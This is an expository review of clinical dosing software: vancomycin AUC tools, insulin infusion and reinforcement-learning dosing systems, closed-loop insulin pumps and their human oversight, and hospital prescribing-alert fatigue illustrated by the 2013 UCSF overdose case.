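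The target applies to serious MRSA infections. Rybak and colleagues urge "extreme caution" in extending it to other bacteria, but the Würzburg programme used it for every patient, although MRSA is rare there. Gundlach and colleagues argue that all patients need protection from kidney injury. That is a good reason to limit high exposures, but it does not show that other infections need an AUC of at least 400.

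### Flags and what the pharmacist does about them

*System Architecture and Operational Principles for a Configurable Clinical Decision Support System* (Rigamonti, Pétermann and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more detailed sets of checks, in which the open-source program Tucuxi-CDSS examines the data before a pharmacokinetic engine computes a dose. The program was developed for the tuberculosis drug rifampicin and the cancer drug imatinib, but the same problems arise in vancomycin software.

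#### The sample has the wrong time

Rigamonti and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 60% of samples for drug monitoring are taken at an inappropriate time. The software can allow for an unusual sampling time only if the time is recorded correctly. Suppose a typical patient receives 1,000 mg of the invented drug every 12 hours, and a nurse draws blood two hours after an injection and the level is 26.5 mg/L. If the record describes the sample as a trough, the software compares it with a predicted level of 13.6 mg/L and estimates that the patient clears the drug slowly. With the same weights as before, it would cut the daily dose from 2,000 to about 1,380 mg, and the AUC would fall from 500 to 345.

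The pharmacist should ask the ward when the last dose started and finished and when the blood was drawn, then correct the record and run the calculation again. If nobody knows, the level needs repeating. Some models are especially sensitive to timing. In *Development and Evaluation of a Vancomycin Pharmacokinetic Model Selection Algorithm* (2026), Hughes, Faldasz and colleagues, who work for the maker of InsightRX, left out one model because small changes in sample time caused large shifts in its estimates.

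#### Kidney function is changing

If the patient on 1,530 mg a day loses half of the estimated clearance, the AUC rises to about 1,000, even though the last update was correct. A rise in creatinine should therefore prompt a new blood level measurement as well as a new calculation. Rybak and colleagues suggest frequent or even daily monitoring for patients with unstable circulation and weekly monitoring for stable ones. In Würzburg, pharmacists gave recent levels more weight when creatinine or the patient's condition changed.

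The pharmacist should stop using the model if a patient's kidney function deteriorates severely. *Impact of model-informed precision dosing in adults receiving vancomycin via continuous infusion* (Van Wynsberge, Grootaert and colleagues, 2024) describes a Belgian trial of dosing software in which patients return to standard dosing if they need dialysis or develop severe kidney injury, such as a tripling of creatinine. In Montefiore's guidance, which is an example of dosing by hand, staff measure a level at any time in patients with acute kidney injury and give another dose only when it falls below 15 mg/L. A flag for rapidly worsening kidney function should therefore block the next maintenance dose until someone has reviewed it.

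#### The level is far from the prediction

Tucuxi-CDSS compares each level with the spread expected in the population. It warns the user when a level falls outside the middle 80% of that spread and gives a stronger warning outside the middle 98%. For the invented drug, the model predicts 20.8 mg/L at steady state. If the spread includes patient variation and measurement error, the milder warning would appear below 12.4 or above 34.9 mg/L, and the stronger one below 8.1 or above 53 mg/L.

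Even if every sample were correct, one in five would trigger a warning, including the one from the slow-clearing patient described earlier, whose true level was 41.7. But a mistake that changed a level from 20 to 30 would not trigger a warning. The pharmacist should check the recorded doses and times, and whether the blood came from the line that was delivering the drug. A repeat level can then show whether the result was real.

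The check is more informative once the software has a first blood level and can compare the next one with the patient's own predicted curve. Without an earlier level, about one patient in twelve would have a result that differs from the prediction by a factor of two or more. Once the software has one level, a difference that large would occur about once in a hundred times, so it more probably means that something has changed or gone wrong.

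#### The patient is unlike the model's population

Rigamonti and colleagues use two limits for covariates outside the studied range. For example, if a model is valid up to age 80, the software might warn the user but still calculate a dose for an age above 82, and return an error for an age above 110, which is more likely to be a typing mistake. If a covariate is missing, the software fills in a default, usually the population median, and warns the user. The resulting dose may look normal even though it is partly based on an average patient's data, so the pharmacist should find the real value before accepting the dose.

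Changing the model can help, but a close fit to one or two levels is weak evidence that the new model is better. In *Subgroup-based model selection to improve the prediction of vancomycin concentrations*, choosing a model by patient subgroup improved precision by 12% in the 148 treatment episodes used to develop the method and by 6% in 67 others. Würzburg's software chose between models for obese patients by how well each fit the measured levels, and one candidate was the model that Hughes and colleagues later rejected as unstable. A better reason to switch is that the new model was developed in patients whose body size or illness is similar to the patient's. If plausible models recommend very different doses, the pharmacist should dose by hand and measure the blood level again soon.

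### Target attainment

Most studies find that more patients reach the target with the software. Gundlach and colleagues compared 216 intensive and intermediate care patients from before the programme with 57 who received AUC-guided dosing. By the fifth day, 55.1% of the earlier group and 70.2% of the later group were in range. The researchers judged the earlier patients by a trough of 10 to 20 mg/L, though, rather than by AUC. When they estimated AUCs for those patients, only 41.7% were in range, so the gap was larger than the main result suggests. But the software that recommended the later doses also estimated whether they had reached the target, so an error in its model could make the later group's results look better than they were.

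Two studies found that newborns reached their vancomycin target more often when software guided the dose. *Prospective validation of a model-informed precision dosing tool for vancomycin treatment* (Kalamees, Soeorg and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 newborns dosed this way with 53 earlier patients. In the software group, 62% reached a trough of 10 to 15 mg/L, compared with 37% of the earlier patients. In *Model-informed precision dosing of vancomycin and amikacin in critically ill neonates*, a 2026 study of 61 newborns, the model's predictions differed from the measured levels by 5.47 mg/L on average. That error is larger than the 5 mg/L width of the first study's target range, so repeat measurements are essential at this age.

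### Kidney injury

Several studies report less kidney injury after hospitals switched from trough-based to AUC-based dosing. The largest in the guideline, with 1,280 patients, found about half the odds of kidney injury with AUC-based dosing (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.80). Other studies give the share of patients injured. The guideline describes the study by Neely and colleagues, and *Rates of Acute Kidney Injury Utilizing Area Under the Concentration–Time Curve* (2025) cites those by D'Amico and Wolfe. The outpatient figures come from *Can pharmacist-driven vancomycin dosing be beneficial in outpatient antibiotic treatment programs?*, a summary by SHEA, a US society for infection control.

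| Study | Patients | Injury with trough monitoring | Injury with AUC monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neely and colleagues | 252 adults over three years | 8% | 0% and 2% in successive years |
| D'Amico and colleagues | 1,024 with obesity | 22.7% | 16.3% |
| Wolfe and colleagues | 254 with obesity | 17.4% | 6.3% |
| Gillet and colleagues | 123 outpatients | 23% | 6.3% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 273 in intensive or intermediate care | 27.8% | 14.0% |

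Such comparisons can be fragile. In the Würzburg study, the earlier patients more often received other drugs that can harm the kidneys, including aminoglycoside antibiotics. After Gundlach and colleagues matched patients on these drugs, age, weight and baseline creatinine, the odds ratio for kidney injury was 0.74, with a confidence interval from 0.26 to 1.9, which is compatible with either a large benefit or considerable harm. Only eight patients in the AUC group had a kidney injury, too few for a firm answer. *Navigating Vancomycin and Acute Kidney Injury* (2025) also found a reduction that was not statistically significant. MIMS's *AUC-based vancomycin dosing tied to reduced AKI incidence in children* (2026) reports fewer injuries in a study of 288 children, which also compared patients from different years.

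It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the software. In the study of 1,280 patients, the median AUC was 705 with trough monitoring and 474 with AUC monitoring, a third lower. In the 2025 obesity study, kidney injury fell by 55% and the median dose in the first 72 hours was 15% lower. A hospital could also reduce exposure without the software by choosing a lower trough target. Neely's comparison is more informative because the trough target was already 10 to 20 mg/L, but it too compared successive years. Hospitals can also calculate an AUC from two levels with simple equations, and several large US centres reported better safety after doing so.

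In a small 2026 study, *Observed Trough-Based Vancomycin Dosing Decisions Versus Model-Predicted Bayesian AUC-Guided Recommendations*, clinicians working from troughs had raised the dose in four of the 12 patients who developed kidney injury. The model would have recommended raising it in none of the 12 and lowering it in seven. However, five of the 12 had an AUC between 400 and 600, so clinicians still need to monitor creatinine when the AUC is in range.

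### Mortality

There is little evidence that the software saves lives. In the outpatient study, deaths from any cause within 90 days did not differ between groups, but with 123 patients the study was too small to detect a realistic difference. A trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to detect a fall in mortality from 10% to 8% with the usual 80% power. The vendor's study of 16 health systems was large enough in principle, but Hughes and colleagues extrapolated the effect on mortality from patients' exposure to vancomycin.

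Better trials are scarce. *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice* (Alghamdi, 2026) found 15 studies, 11 of them on vancomycin, and did not formally assess their risk of bias. *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* (Esposito, Fainardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of three trial registries in August 2026 that found one randomised study of conventional model-informed dosing for antibiotics. It does not count better target attainment as a clinical benefit unless patients also do better.

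The Belgian trial randomly assigns adults on 11 wards to software or standard dosing. Its main outcome is the share of patients whose AUC between 48 and 72 hours is in the target range, and kidney injury is a secondary outcome. Patients in intensive care and those with a starting creatinine above 2.5 mg/dL are excluded, so the trial will provide little evidence about the patients whose clearance is hardest to predict. InsightRX supplies the software, which carries the CE mark that European law requires for medical devices.

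### How developers test a dosing tool

Rigamonti and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks that software does what its developers intended, from validation, which checks that the intended behavior is right. To verify Tucuxi-CDSS, they tested its components separately and ran complete cases with known answers. They also used a fuzzer, a program that corrupts input files at random, for example by deleting units or entering impossible dates. The fuzzer exposed errors in how the software read malformed files, and the developers corrected those errors.

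The developers validated the software by comparing it with a human expert on 60 virtual imatinib patients. Someone outside the development team added errors to the data, so they did not know what to look for.

| | Software | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases detected | 53% | 45% |
| Sound cases correctly left unflagged | 83% | 100% |
| Patients brought to target or kept there | 55% | 37% |
| Patients harmed by a dose change | 4 | 0 |

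Both missed about half of the faulty cases, and the difference in detection could be due to chance. Only 22% of patients were in range at the start, so the software helped more patients than it harmed by changing doses more often. But all four harmful changes moved a patient out of range after the software missed an error such as a mislabelled sample or a rounded sampling time. Rigamonti and colleagues note that the resulting exposures were still generally tolerable for imatinib. Vancomycin has a smaller safety margin, since kidney injury becomes more common not far above the target.

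Real patients also may not follow the equations that generated the virtual patients. The developers have no results yet on patient outcomes, and they have not measured how often staff would dismiss the warnings. The program is a research tool and is not certified for clinical use.

The software leaves several judgements to the clinician, who has to approve every dose. It cannot detect that a model is wrong for a patient who falls within the model's stated limits, or that a plausible number in the record is false. In the developers' example report, the software recommends a dose even though the patient's weight exceeds the model's limit. The report shows a warning in the left-hand column, with the patient's details, and the recommended dose on the right. A clinician who reads only the recommendation could miss such warnings, so Rigamonti and colleagues plan to move them next to the dose.

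## Insulin: hospital infusion software and pumps that adjust themselves

Insulin lowers blood glucose, and a bedside meter can show the effect within hours. Insulin software can therefore correct a dose the same morning, whereas a warfarin clinic waits days for the INR to settle. Too much insulin also causes harm faster than too much warfarin, through hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to seizures and loss of consciousness. Studies commonly count readings below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) as low and those below 40 mg/dL (2.2 mmol/L) as severely low.

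### From a glucose reading to a pump rate

Acute illness can raise glucose even in people without diabetes. In intensive care, nurses treat high glucose with an insulin drip into a vein. Programs such as EndoTool and Glucommander use each glucose value to calculate the drip's pump rate and the time of the next check, and a nurse confirms the rate before it takes effect. *Design and implementation of GRIP* (Vogelzang, Zijlstra and Nijsten, 2005) describes an early Dutch program of this kind. It fetched each glucose value from the laboratory database, prompted the nurse for other clinical information, and then recommended a pump rate and the time until the next sample.

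Other systems connect the program to the pump. Space GlucoseControl combines infusion pumps with an algorithm that predicts glucose, but nurses still run it. Amrein, Kachel and colleagues tested it in Austria and Switzerland (*Glucose control in intensive care*, 2014).

An invented rule can show how the rate follows from the reading:

pump rate in units per hour = 0.02 × (glucose in mg/dL − 60)

Suppose a patient's tube feed raises glucose by 40 mg/dL an hour and each unit of insulin lowers it by 20. At a glucose of 160, the rule gives 2 units an hour, which balances the feed and keeps glucose at 160. *GlucoSTRESS*, a Portuguese intensive care project, reports that the more conservative recommendations for critically ill patients are to keep glucose between 140 and 180 mg/dL, so this patient is within range.

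### When the check is late

Now the feed stops, perhaps because the tube is blocked, and nobody tells the program. The next check is due in an hour.

| Hours after the feed stops | Glucose with hourly checks | New pump rate | Glucose without checks | Pump rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 mg/dL | 2.0 units/h | 160 mg/dL | 2.0 units/h |
| 1 | 120 mg/dL | 1.2 units/h | 120 mg/dL | 2.0 units/h |
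| 2 | 96 mg/dL | 0.7 units/h | 80 mg/dL | 2.0 units/h |
| 3 | 82 mg/dL | 0.4 units/h | 40 mg/dL | 2.0 units/h |

Real patients do not respond this neatly, because insulin takes time to act and the body counteracts falling glucose. But the program made no mistake in either case. The rate of 2 units an hour was right when the nurse confirmed it, and it became dangerous only because the patient's condition changed and nobody measured their glucose again.

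A blocking flag also has less effect on a drip. When a vancomycin result is missing, blocking the next dose means the patient receives no more drug. With an insulin drip, the program can refuse to recommend a new rate if a glucose check is missing, but a separate pump keeps running at the old one. The flag protects the patient only if somebody responds to it or the pump can slow down on its own.

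The best evidence on late checks comes from GlucoStabilizer, another infusion program. *Computerized intensive insulin dosing can mitigate hypoglycemia and achieve tight glycemic control* (2009) reports that nearly 90% of patients reached a glucose of 3.9 to 6.7 mmol/L (70 to 121 mg/dL) and then stayed in that range 96% of the time. Tests were due every hour, and 67% of the severe hypoglycaemic episodes were associated with delayed tests. This does not prove that delay caused the episodes, since a nurse may be late because the patient is very ill. The low target also left little room for delay, because a patient at 95 mg/dL is only 25 above the lower limit of 70, compared with 90 for someone at 160.

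Checking more often reduces the risk but takes staff time. *GlucoSTRESS* cites an estimate that glucose control for one patient can take up to two hours of work, most of it by nurses. In the invented case, glucose would take two and a quarter hours to fall from 160 to 70, so a program that set a two-hour interval between checks would leave a margin of 15 minutes.

A glucose reading can be wrong even when it is taken on time. *Variability in Intravenous Insulin Infusion Management in Italian Intensive Care Units* (2026) warns that capillary and venous readings may be less reliable when a patient's circulation is unstable. Under the invented rule, a reading that is 40 mg/dL too high adds 0.8 units of insulin an hour, which lowers glucose by an extra 16 mg/dL every hour until the next test.

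### Hypoglycaemia with infusion software

*Computer versus paper insulin protocol for managing hyperglycemia in three ICUs* (2015) compared EndoTool with a paper protocol.

| | EndoTool | Paper protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Median glucose | 141.5 mg/dL | 159.9 mg/dL |
| Patients with at least 10% of readings at 200 mg/dL or more | 35.2% | 64.1% |
| Patients with any reading below 70 mg/dL | 11.7% | 9.3% |
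| Low readings per 100 patient-days on the protocol | 5.65 | 3.43 |
| Patients with a reading below 40 mg/dL | 1 of 179 | 4 of 580 |

EndoTool controlled high glucose better, but low readings were 1.65 times as frequent (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.45). The share of patients who had any low reading barely differed, so some of the extra lows may be repeats in the same people. More frequent testing would also find more lows, and when average glucose is lower, a smaller drop is enough to cause one. The data on severe hypoglycaemia are too sparse to support a conclusion, since one case in 179 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

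Routine use of Space GlucoseControl appears safer. In *Space GlucoseControl system for blood glucose control in intensive care patients* (2016), glucose was in the target range 83% of the time, and only four patients (0.8%) had a reading below 2.2 mmol/L. The paper compares this with a 6.8% hypoglycaemia rate under the computer-assisted protocol in NICE-SUGAR, a large trial of tight glucose control. But the 2016 study had no control group, and according to the GlucoStabilizer study, such comparisons are unreasonable because targets, patients and definitions differ.

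### The May 2026 clearance of EndoTool IV Cloud

The FDA cleared EndoTool IV Cloud 1.0 on 1 May 2026, six weeks after receiving the application (FDA, 2026). The applicant, Glooko, announced the clearance on 14 May. Glooko (2026) calls the product the first cleared cloud-based platform for patient-specific insulin dosing and expects to launch it before the end of the year. According to *FDA Grants 510(k) Clearance for Glooko’s EndoTool IV Cloud Insulin Dosing Platform* (Pennic, 2026), Glooko bought the manufacturer, Monarch Medical Technologies, in September 2025.

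The software is for trained professionals treating inpatients aged two or older who weigh at least 12 kg. It recommends insulin drip rates, carbohydrate when glucose is too low, and injected insulin when the patient comes off the drip. FDA lists it as a drug dose calculator in Class II, the middle of its three risk classes. The regulation it falls under, 21 CFR 868.1890, is for calculators of normal lung function, so the category fits loosely. Whether dosing software needs clearance at all depends on whether FDA treats it as advice or as a device.

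FDA cleared the new version without requiring clinical testing. The 510(k) application compared it with EndoTool IV 3.1, which uses the same core algorithm, and the company tested the software under IEC 62304, an international standard for developing and maintaining medical software. Tests with known answers can catch a program that misreads a somewhat high glucose of 10 mmol/L (180 mg/dL) as 10 mg/dL and so withholds insulin from a patient who needs it, but they cannot show whether nurses on a busy ward will check glucose on time.

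Both versions of the indications warn against basing a decision solely on the software, but the new version adds that the professional must make the final dose decision after considering the patient's overall condition. The application describes the changes to the indications as minor clarifications. The added wording formally requires human oversight, but the hospital has to give the professional the time and information to disagree with the software.

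Clinicians also need a separate potassium result, because insulin moves potassium from the blood into cells and a glucose reading does not detect the drop. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* (2026) urges caution in patients whose potassium is low or near the bottom of the normal range, because a further drop can be life-threatening.

Pennic repeats the company's claims that the EndoTool algorithm reduces hypoglycaemia and needs fewer checks. The three-ICU study found more low readings with EndoTool than with a paper protocol, which raises the question of what the company compared it with. Cloud hosting also adds a new way to fail, because the new version needs a connection to Amazon's servers, whereas hospitals could install the earlier one on their own. If the connection drops, the drip still needs adjusting, so nurses must have a paper protocol ready and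 know how to use it. Central updates save work for hospitals, but a faulty update could reach many of them at once.

### RL-DITR: a learned policy for ward insulin

On ordinary wards, most patients who need insulin get it by injection, and clinicians usually adjust the doses once or twice a day. Wang, Liu and colleagues built RL-DITR to recommend these doses for people with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies respond poorly to their own insulin (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 2023). They trained it in four steps.

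1. They collected hospital records from 12,981 inpatients in Shanghai and divided each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime.
2. They trained a patient model to predict the next glucose value from the patient's history and insulin dose.
3. A second model, the policy, proposed doses. The patient model predicted the response, and a reward formula scored the resulting glucose from −1 to 1.
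4. Training also penalised the policy for departing from the doses that clinicians had actually given.

The last step keeps the policy close to ordinary practice, which matters because the other parts have limits. The patient model's predictions were off by 2.13 mmol/L on average, so a patient with a predicted glucose of 5.5 mmol/L could easily be at 3.4, which is low. The reward formula gives every reading below 70 mg/dL the same score of −1, so a reading of 69 is penalized as much as a reading of 35, which is an emergency.

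Wang and colleagues first compared RL-DITR's doses with an expert panel's. They differed by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. About 81% of RL-DITR's recommendations changed the dose in the same direction as the panel and came within 20% of the panel's dose, and the rest would have needed closer review.

The trial in patients ran from June to October 2022 and had 16 participants, each treated for up to five days. The treating physician confirmed the insulin regimen twice a day and could reject any recommendation. Physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Mean glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia.

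But the trial had no control group. The patients ate standard hospital meals, had no scheduled exercise and were in a specialist ward, all of which could improve their glucose. When planning the trial, the investigators assumed a fall of about 2.5 mmol/L, based on earlier results with clinicians' dosing, and they saw about the same fall with RL-DITR. The result is encouraging as a test of feasibility but gives no reason to think the software did better than the ward's own physicians.

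### A larger trial of a related system

The same research group has published a larger randomised trial of a different system, iNCDSS. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial. *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had introduced the system in a separate study. The larger trial recruited from October 2021 to September 2022, so most of it took place before the RL-DITR trial.

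| | RL-DITR | iNCDSS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16, all with the software | 75 with the software, 74 with senior physicians |
| Who approved doses | Physician, twice a day | Physician, on morning rounds |
| Recommendations adopted | 90.2% | 98.9% (752 of 760) |
| Time at 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% in the first 24 hours, 85.5% in the last | 76.4% with the software, 73.6% with physicians |
| Severe hypoglycaemia | None | None in either group |

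Ying and colleagues set out to show that time in range with the software was at most 6 percentage points lower than with senior endocrinologists. The difference was 2.7 points in the software's favour, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0, so the trial met its aim but did not show that the software was better. No severe episodes occurred among 75 patients over five days, but the true rate could still be as high as 4%.

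The trial also excluded people with severe kidney, liver or heart disease, severe infections or planned surgery. These patients' insulin needs change fastest, and staff on a general ward would most want help with them. UpDoc, a language-model agent, adjusts insulin for people at home, where conditions differ again because people choose their own meals.

Physicians rejected only eight recommendations, so patients received almost exactly the doses the software recommended, which makes the trial a good test of the software. But as in the 1998 warfarin trial, the high acceptance rate doesn't show whether physicians would have caught a bad dose. A direct test would insert some wrong doses and count the rejections, as the developers of Tucuxi-CDSS did with faulty data.

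Familiarity with a system can also change how often clinicians accept its recommendations. In an earlier stage of the RL-DITR work, endocrinologists at the bedside reviewed 40 regimens, then repeated the review at least two weeks later, after working with the system. They adopted 77.5% of the recommendations the second time, more than in the first review. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust, but automation bias would produce the same increase.

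Insulin needs can change quickly after heart surgery. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) describes GLUCOSE, a system trained on data from 5,228 heart surgery patients. GLUCOSE scored better than clinicians on estimated reward, but that estimate comes from records of patients whom clinicians treated, so it depends on assumptions about what would have happened with other doses.

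### Sensor, controller and pump

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes almost no insulin. Patients need a steady background supply, called basal insulin, and larger doses, called boluses, with meals or to correct a high glucose reading. Automated insulin delivery links a glucose sensor worn on the body, a control program and an insulin pump in a closed loop. The sensor sends a reading every few minutes, and the program uses it to set the pump's rate.

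Most current systems are hybrid closed loops. They adjust basal insulin on their own, even during sleep, but rely on the user to announce meals and start boluses. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses these systems as a worked example in its framework for human oversight and mentions two common types of controller. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller reacts to how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Model predictive control forecasts glucose under several possible schedules of insulin rates, applies only the first step of the best one and recalculates when the next reading arrives.

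The pump's controller has to account for insulin on board, which is insulin already delivered that has not finished acting. Suppose one unit lowers a user's glucose by 50 mg/dL. The sensor reads 180 and the target is 120, so the user needs 60 / 50 = 1.2 units. If 1.0 unit from an earlier bolus is still active, the correct addition is 0.2 units. A controller that did not subtract the active insulin would give the full 1.2 units, and glucose would fall to 180 − 2.2 × 50 = 70 mg/dL.

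Learned controllers have so far matched but not beaten the established ones. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (2026) describes a pilot crossover trial in which a neural network kept users' glucose in range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for model predictive control. The neural network needed a sixth of the computation, which is useful in a small battery-powered device. Other researchers want to remove the need for users to announce meals. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (2026) includes a reinforcement-learning method for this, but its developers evaluated it on virtual patients.

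The label "AI-assisted" covers both these pumps and ward software such as iNCDSS. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), a review of randomised trials, cautions that the label does not refer to a single technology. A good result with a pump that reads glucose every few minutes is therefore weak evidence of how well a program that a physician consults once a day works.

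### When the data are wrong or missing

A closed loop acts on a wrong reading at once, so dose limits have to provide some of the protection that a nurse's review provides in hospital. Suppose the sensor reads far too high for an hour in the same user, whose glucose stays at 150 on a basal rate of 1 unit an hour. If the controller may raise the rate to 3 units an hour, the user receives 2 extra units, enough to bring glucose down to 50. With a limit of 2 units an hour, glucose would fall only to 100, but the controller would also respond more slowly when glucose really is high.

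False low readings are less dangerous at first. One example is a compression low, which can occur when someone sleeps on the sensor (Gaube et al.). If the pump stops for an hour in response, this user misses one unit and glucose rises by about 50. A long interruption is more serious, because without insulin a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood.

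When the sensor signal disappears, returning to the user's preset basal rate is safer than holding the last automatic rate. The controller may have set 3 units an hour to deal with a meal, and that rate would be far too high two hours later. The preset rate suits an ordinary hour but can still be wrong after exercise or during illness, so the user should check glucose with a finger-prick test and dose by hand until the sensor works again.

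A blocked pump is hard to recognise because glucose may be the only abnormal reading. The controller counts insulin that the pump has recorded as delivered. If that insulin never entered the body, the controller overestimates insulin on board and holds back further doses while glucose rises.

### The user as supervisor

Gaube and colleagues describe the patient as the main overseer, with the authority to override a dose, change the target or turn the automation off. Parents, other caregivers and school nurses may take this role for a child. Their example lists the failures and the possible responses separately, and the two can be combined like this:

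| Problem | What the user may notice | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads falsely low | Low alarm without shakiness or sweating | Finger-prick test before eating sugar, if there is time |
| Signal lost | No current reading | Finger-prick test, then manual dosing |
| Blocked pump | Glucose rises despite the insulin on record | Check the pump and replace the missing insulin by another route |
| Too few carbohydrates entered | Trend arrow points up after a meal | Correction bolus, allowing for insulin on board |
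| Unplanned exercise | Glucose falling faster than usual | Higher temporary target, or suspend delivery |

The user therefore still has to estimate carbohydrates, start meal boluses, answer alarms and compare the display with how they feel every day. Gaube and colleagues warn that automation can make users less vigilant and mask symptoms. Users also tire of alarms, and automation bias can lead them to trust the display over how they feel.

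Under the framework, oversight succeeds only if the user has the right information, notices it, interprets it correctly, is able to act and has a useful action available. When an alarm sounds at three in the morning, a correct low glucose reading meets only the first condition. The alarm must also wake the user, who must recognise that the low is real rather than a false reading caused by pressure on the sensor, and must have sugar within reach. Hypoglycaemia can itself cause confusion or unconsciousness, so the user may be unable to respond when oversight is most needed. Louder alarms help, but having a second person receive the alert is a better safeguard.

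Clinicians and manufacturers provide slower oversight. Clinicians review the downloaded data, typically every quarter, and adjust settings such as how strongly the controller assumes insulin works. Manufacturers look for faults across many users and send software updates. Clinicians can find patterns that a user has stopped noticing, such as high glucose after every breakfast, but a wrong setting could stay in use for up to three months between visits. The logs may also not explain a pattern, because users often don't record illness and exercise.

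For high-risk systems, the framework also calls for a third layer, in which compliance staff enforce rules and can demand corrections. According to the insulin example, regulators supervise these devices heavily, but the example covers only the first two layers in detail. It therefore leaves open who could stop a faulty update, and how quickly, once the manufacturer has sent it to thousands of pumps. Users can protect themselves by turning off the automation, but only if someone has told them about the update and they still know how to dose by hand.

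## Hospital prescribing alerts: how clinicians respond to flags

In 2013, a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital gave a 16-year-old boy about 39 times the intended dose of an antibiotic. A doctor, not a dosing agent, had entered the dose by mistake in the electronic health record, which shows an alert when an order exceeds its dose limits. Hospital staff see thousands of these alerts, so their responses give a good idea of what happens to any monitoring flag on a busy ward.

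### How one tablet became 39

A boy with a rare genetic condition that causes repeated infections was in hospital for a colonoscopy. He regularly took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day. Salber explains in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* that a pharmacist asked the resident, a doctor in training, to change the dose in her first order to 160 mg. She typed 160, meaning milligrams, but the ordering screen had kept the unit from the earlier entry, milligrams per kilogram.

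Intended: 160 mg = 1 tablet

Recorded: 160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg = 38.5 tablets

The patient's weight follows from the 38.5 tablets that Salber reports, which other accounts round to 39. This kind of mistake multiplies the intended dose by the patient's weight in kilograms. A 70 kg adult would get 70 times the intended dose, and a 3 kg newborn would get three times. The newborn's overdose is smaller but much easier to miss, because staff don't have to open dozens of packets to prepare it.

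Robert Wachter, a senior UCSF physician, later interviewed the staff involved. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), he says there were five or six chances to catch the error after the doctor made it.

| Point | What happened |
|---|---|
| Alert to the doctor | She dismissed it |
| Alert to the pharmacist | The pharmacist, who shared a cramped room with three others and saw alerts on almost every drug, dismissed it too |
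| Dispensing robot | It collected all the tablets, where a technician filling the order by hand would probably have stopped to ask |
| Nurse | She found the order strange but was working on an unfamiliar ward and did not want to look foolish |
| Barcode scan | It matched the order, so it seemed to confirm the dose |
| Patient | His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure |

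The nurse came closest to stopping the dose. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and scanned the first tablet instead. The scan reassured her, although her doubt was justified. The scanner only checks that a nurse gives what the order specifies, so it cannot detect a wrong order.

Successive checks protect a patient well only if each person judges the dose independently. If five independent checks each missed one error in ten, only one error in 100,000 would get past all five. But the nurse knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and took that as evidence that it was right. When people reason this way, five checks may catch few more errors than one check would.

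*Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (The Hospitalist, 2016) reports that staff discovered the overdose only after the boy complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling. He then had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

UCSF fired nobody and decided to discuss the case openly because other hospitals were seeing similar errors with their new systems. Open discussion helps other hospitals but does not change a default unit. *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), an interview on the university's site, lists no changes to the ordering screen, the robot or the barcode check. Prescribing remained a problem at UCSF. According to a later UCSF proposal for reducing medication errors, 15 of 36 errors during part of the 2024 fiscal year involved prescriber issues.

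### Why clinicians dismiss alerts

People who see too many warnings stop reacting to them, which is called alert fatigue. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer funded by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, explains that most prescribing alerts have no clinical importance, so clinicians are usually right to ignore them. But they then ignore the important ones too. Colleagues had advised the resident in San Francisco to "just ignore the alerts".

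Wachter reports in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that UCSF doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts a month and pharmacists received 160,000, which is more than 200 an hour for the pharmacists as a group, day and night. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites a large academic hospital where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, so only about four per admission mattered. The hospital redesigned the system and cut the volume by 75%, to about 12 per admission. Even if those 12 included all four important alerts, two-thirds of them were still clinically insignificant.

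Override rates vary widely with the type of alert.

| Alert | Overridden |
|---|---|
| Interactions between drugs, several health systems | 49% to 96%, with a median of 87% |
| Blood pressure treatment in chronic kidney disease | 742 of 1,243 (60%) |
| Painkillers that a patient's genes make riskier | 882 of 2,361 (37%) |

The first row comes from earlier work that the review cites. An override rate alone cannot show whether clinicians were right to override alerts, as the other two alerts illustrate.

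*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports the reasons clinicians gave for overriding the blood pressure alert. The most common, in 283 cases, was that they would repeat the measurement. In another 188 they planned to review the chart, and in 179 to talk with the patient. So in 88% of overrides, the clinician chose a sensible next step rather than rejecting the advice. But these are only intentions, and a clinician who forgets to repeat the measurement helps the patient no more than one who ignored the alert, so the software should turn the plan into a task with a date. Some clinicians wrote that the decision belonged to another physician, which is reasonable only if that physician sees the alert.

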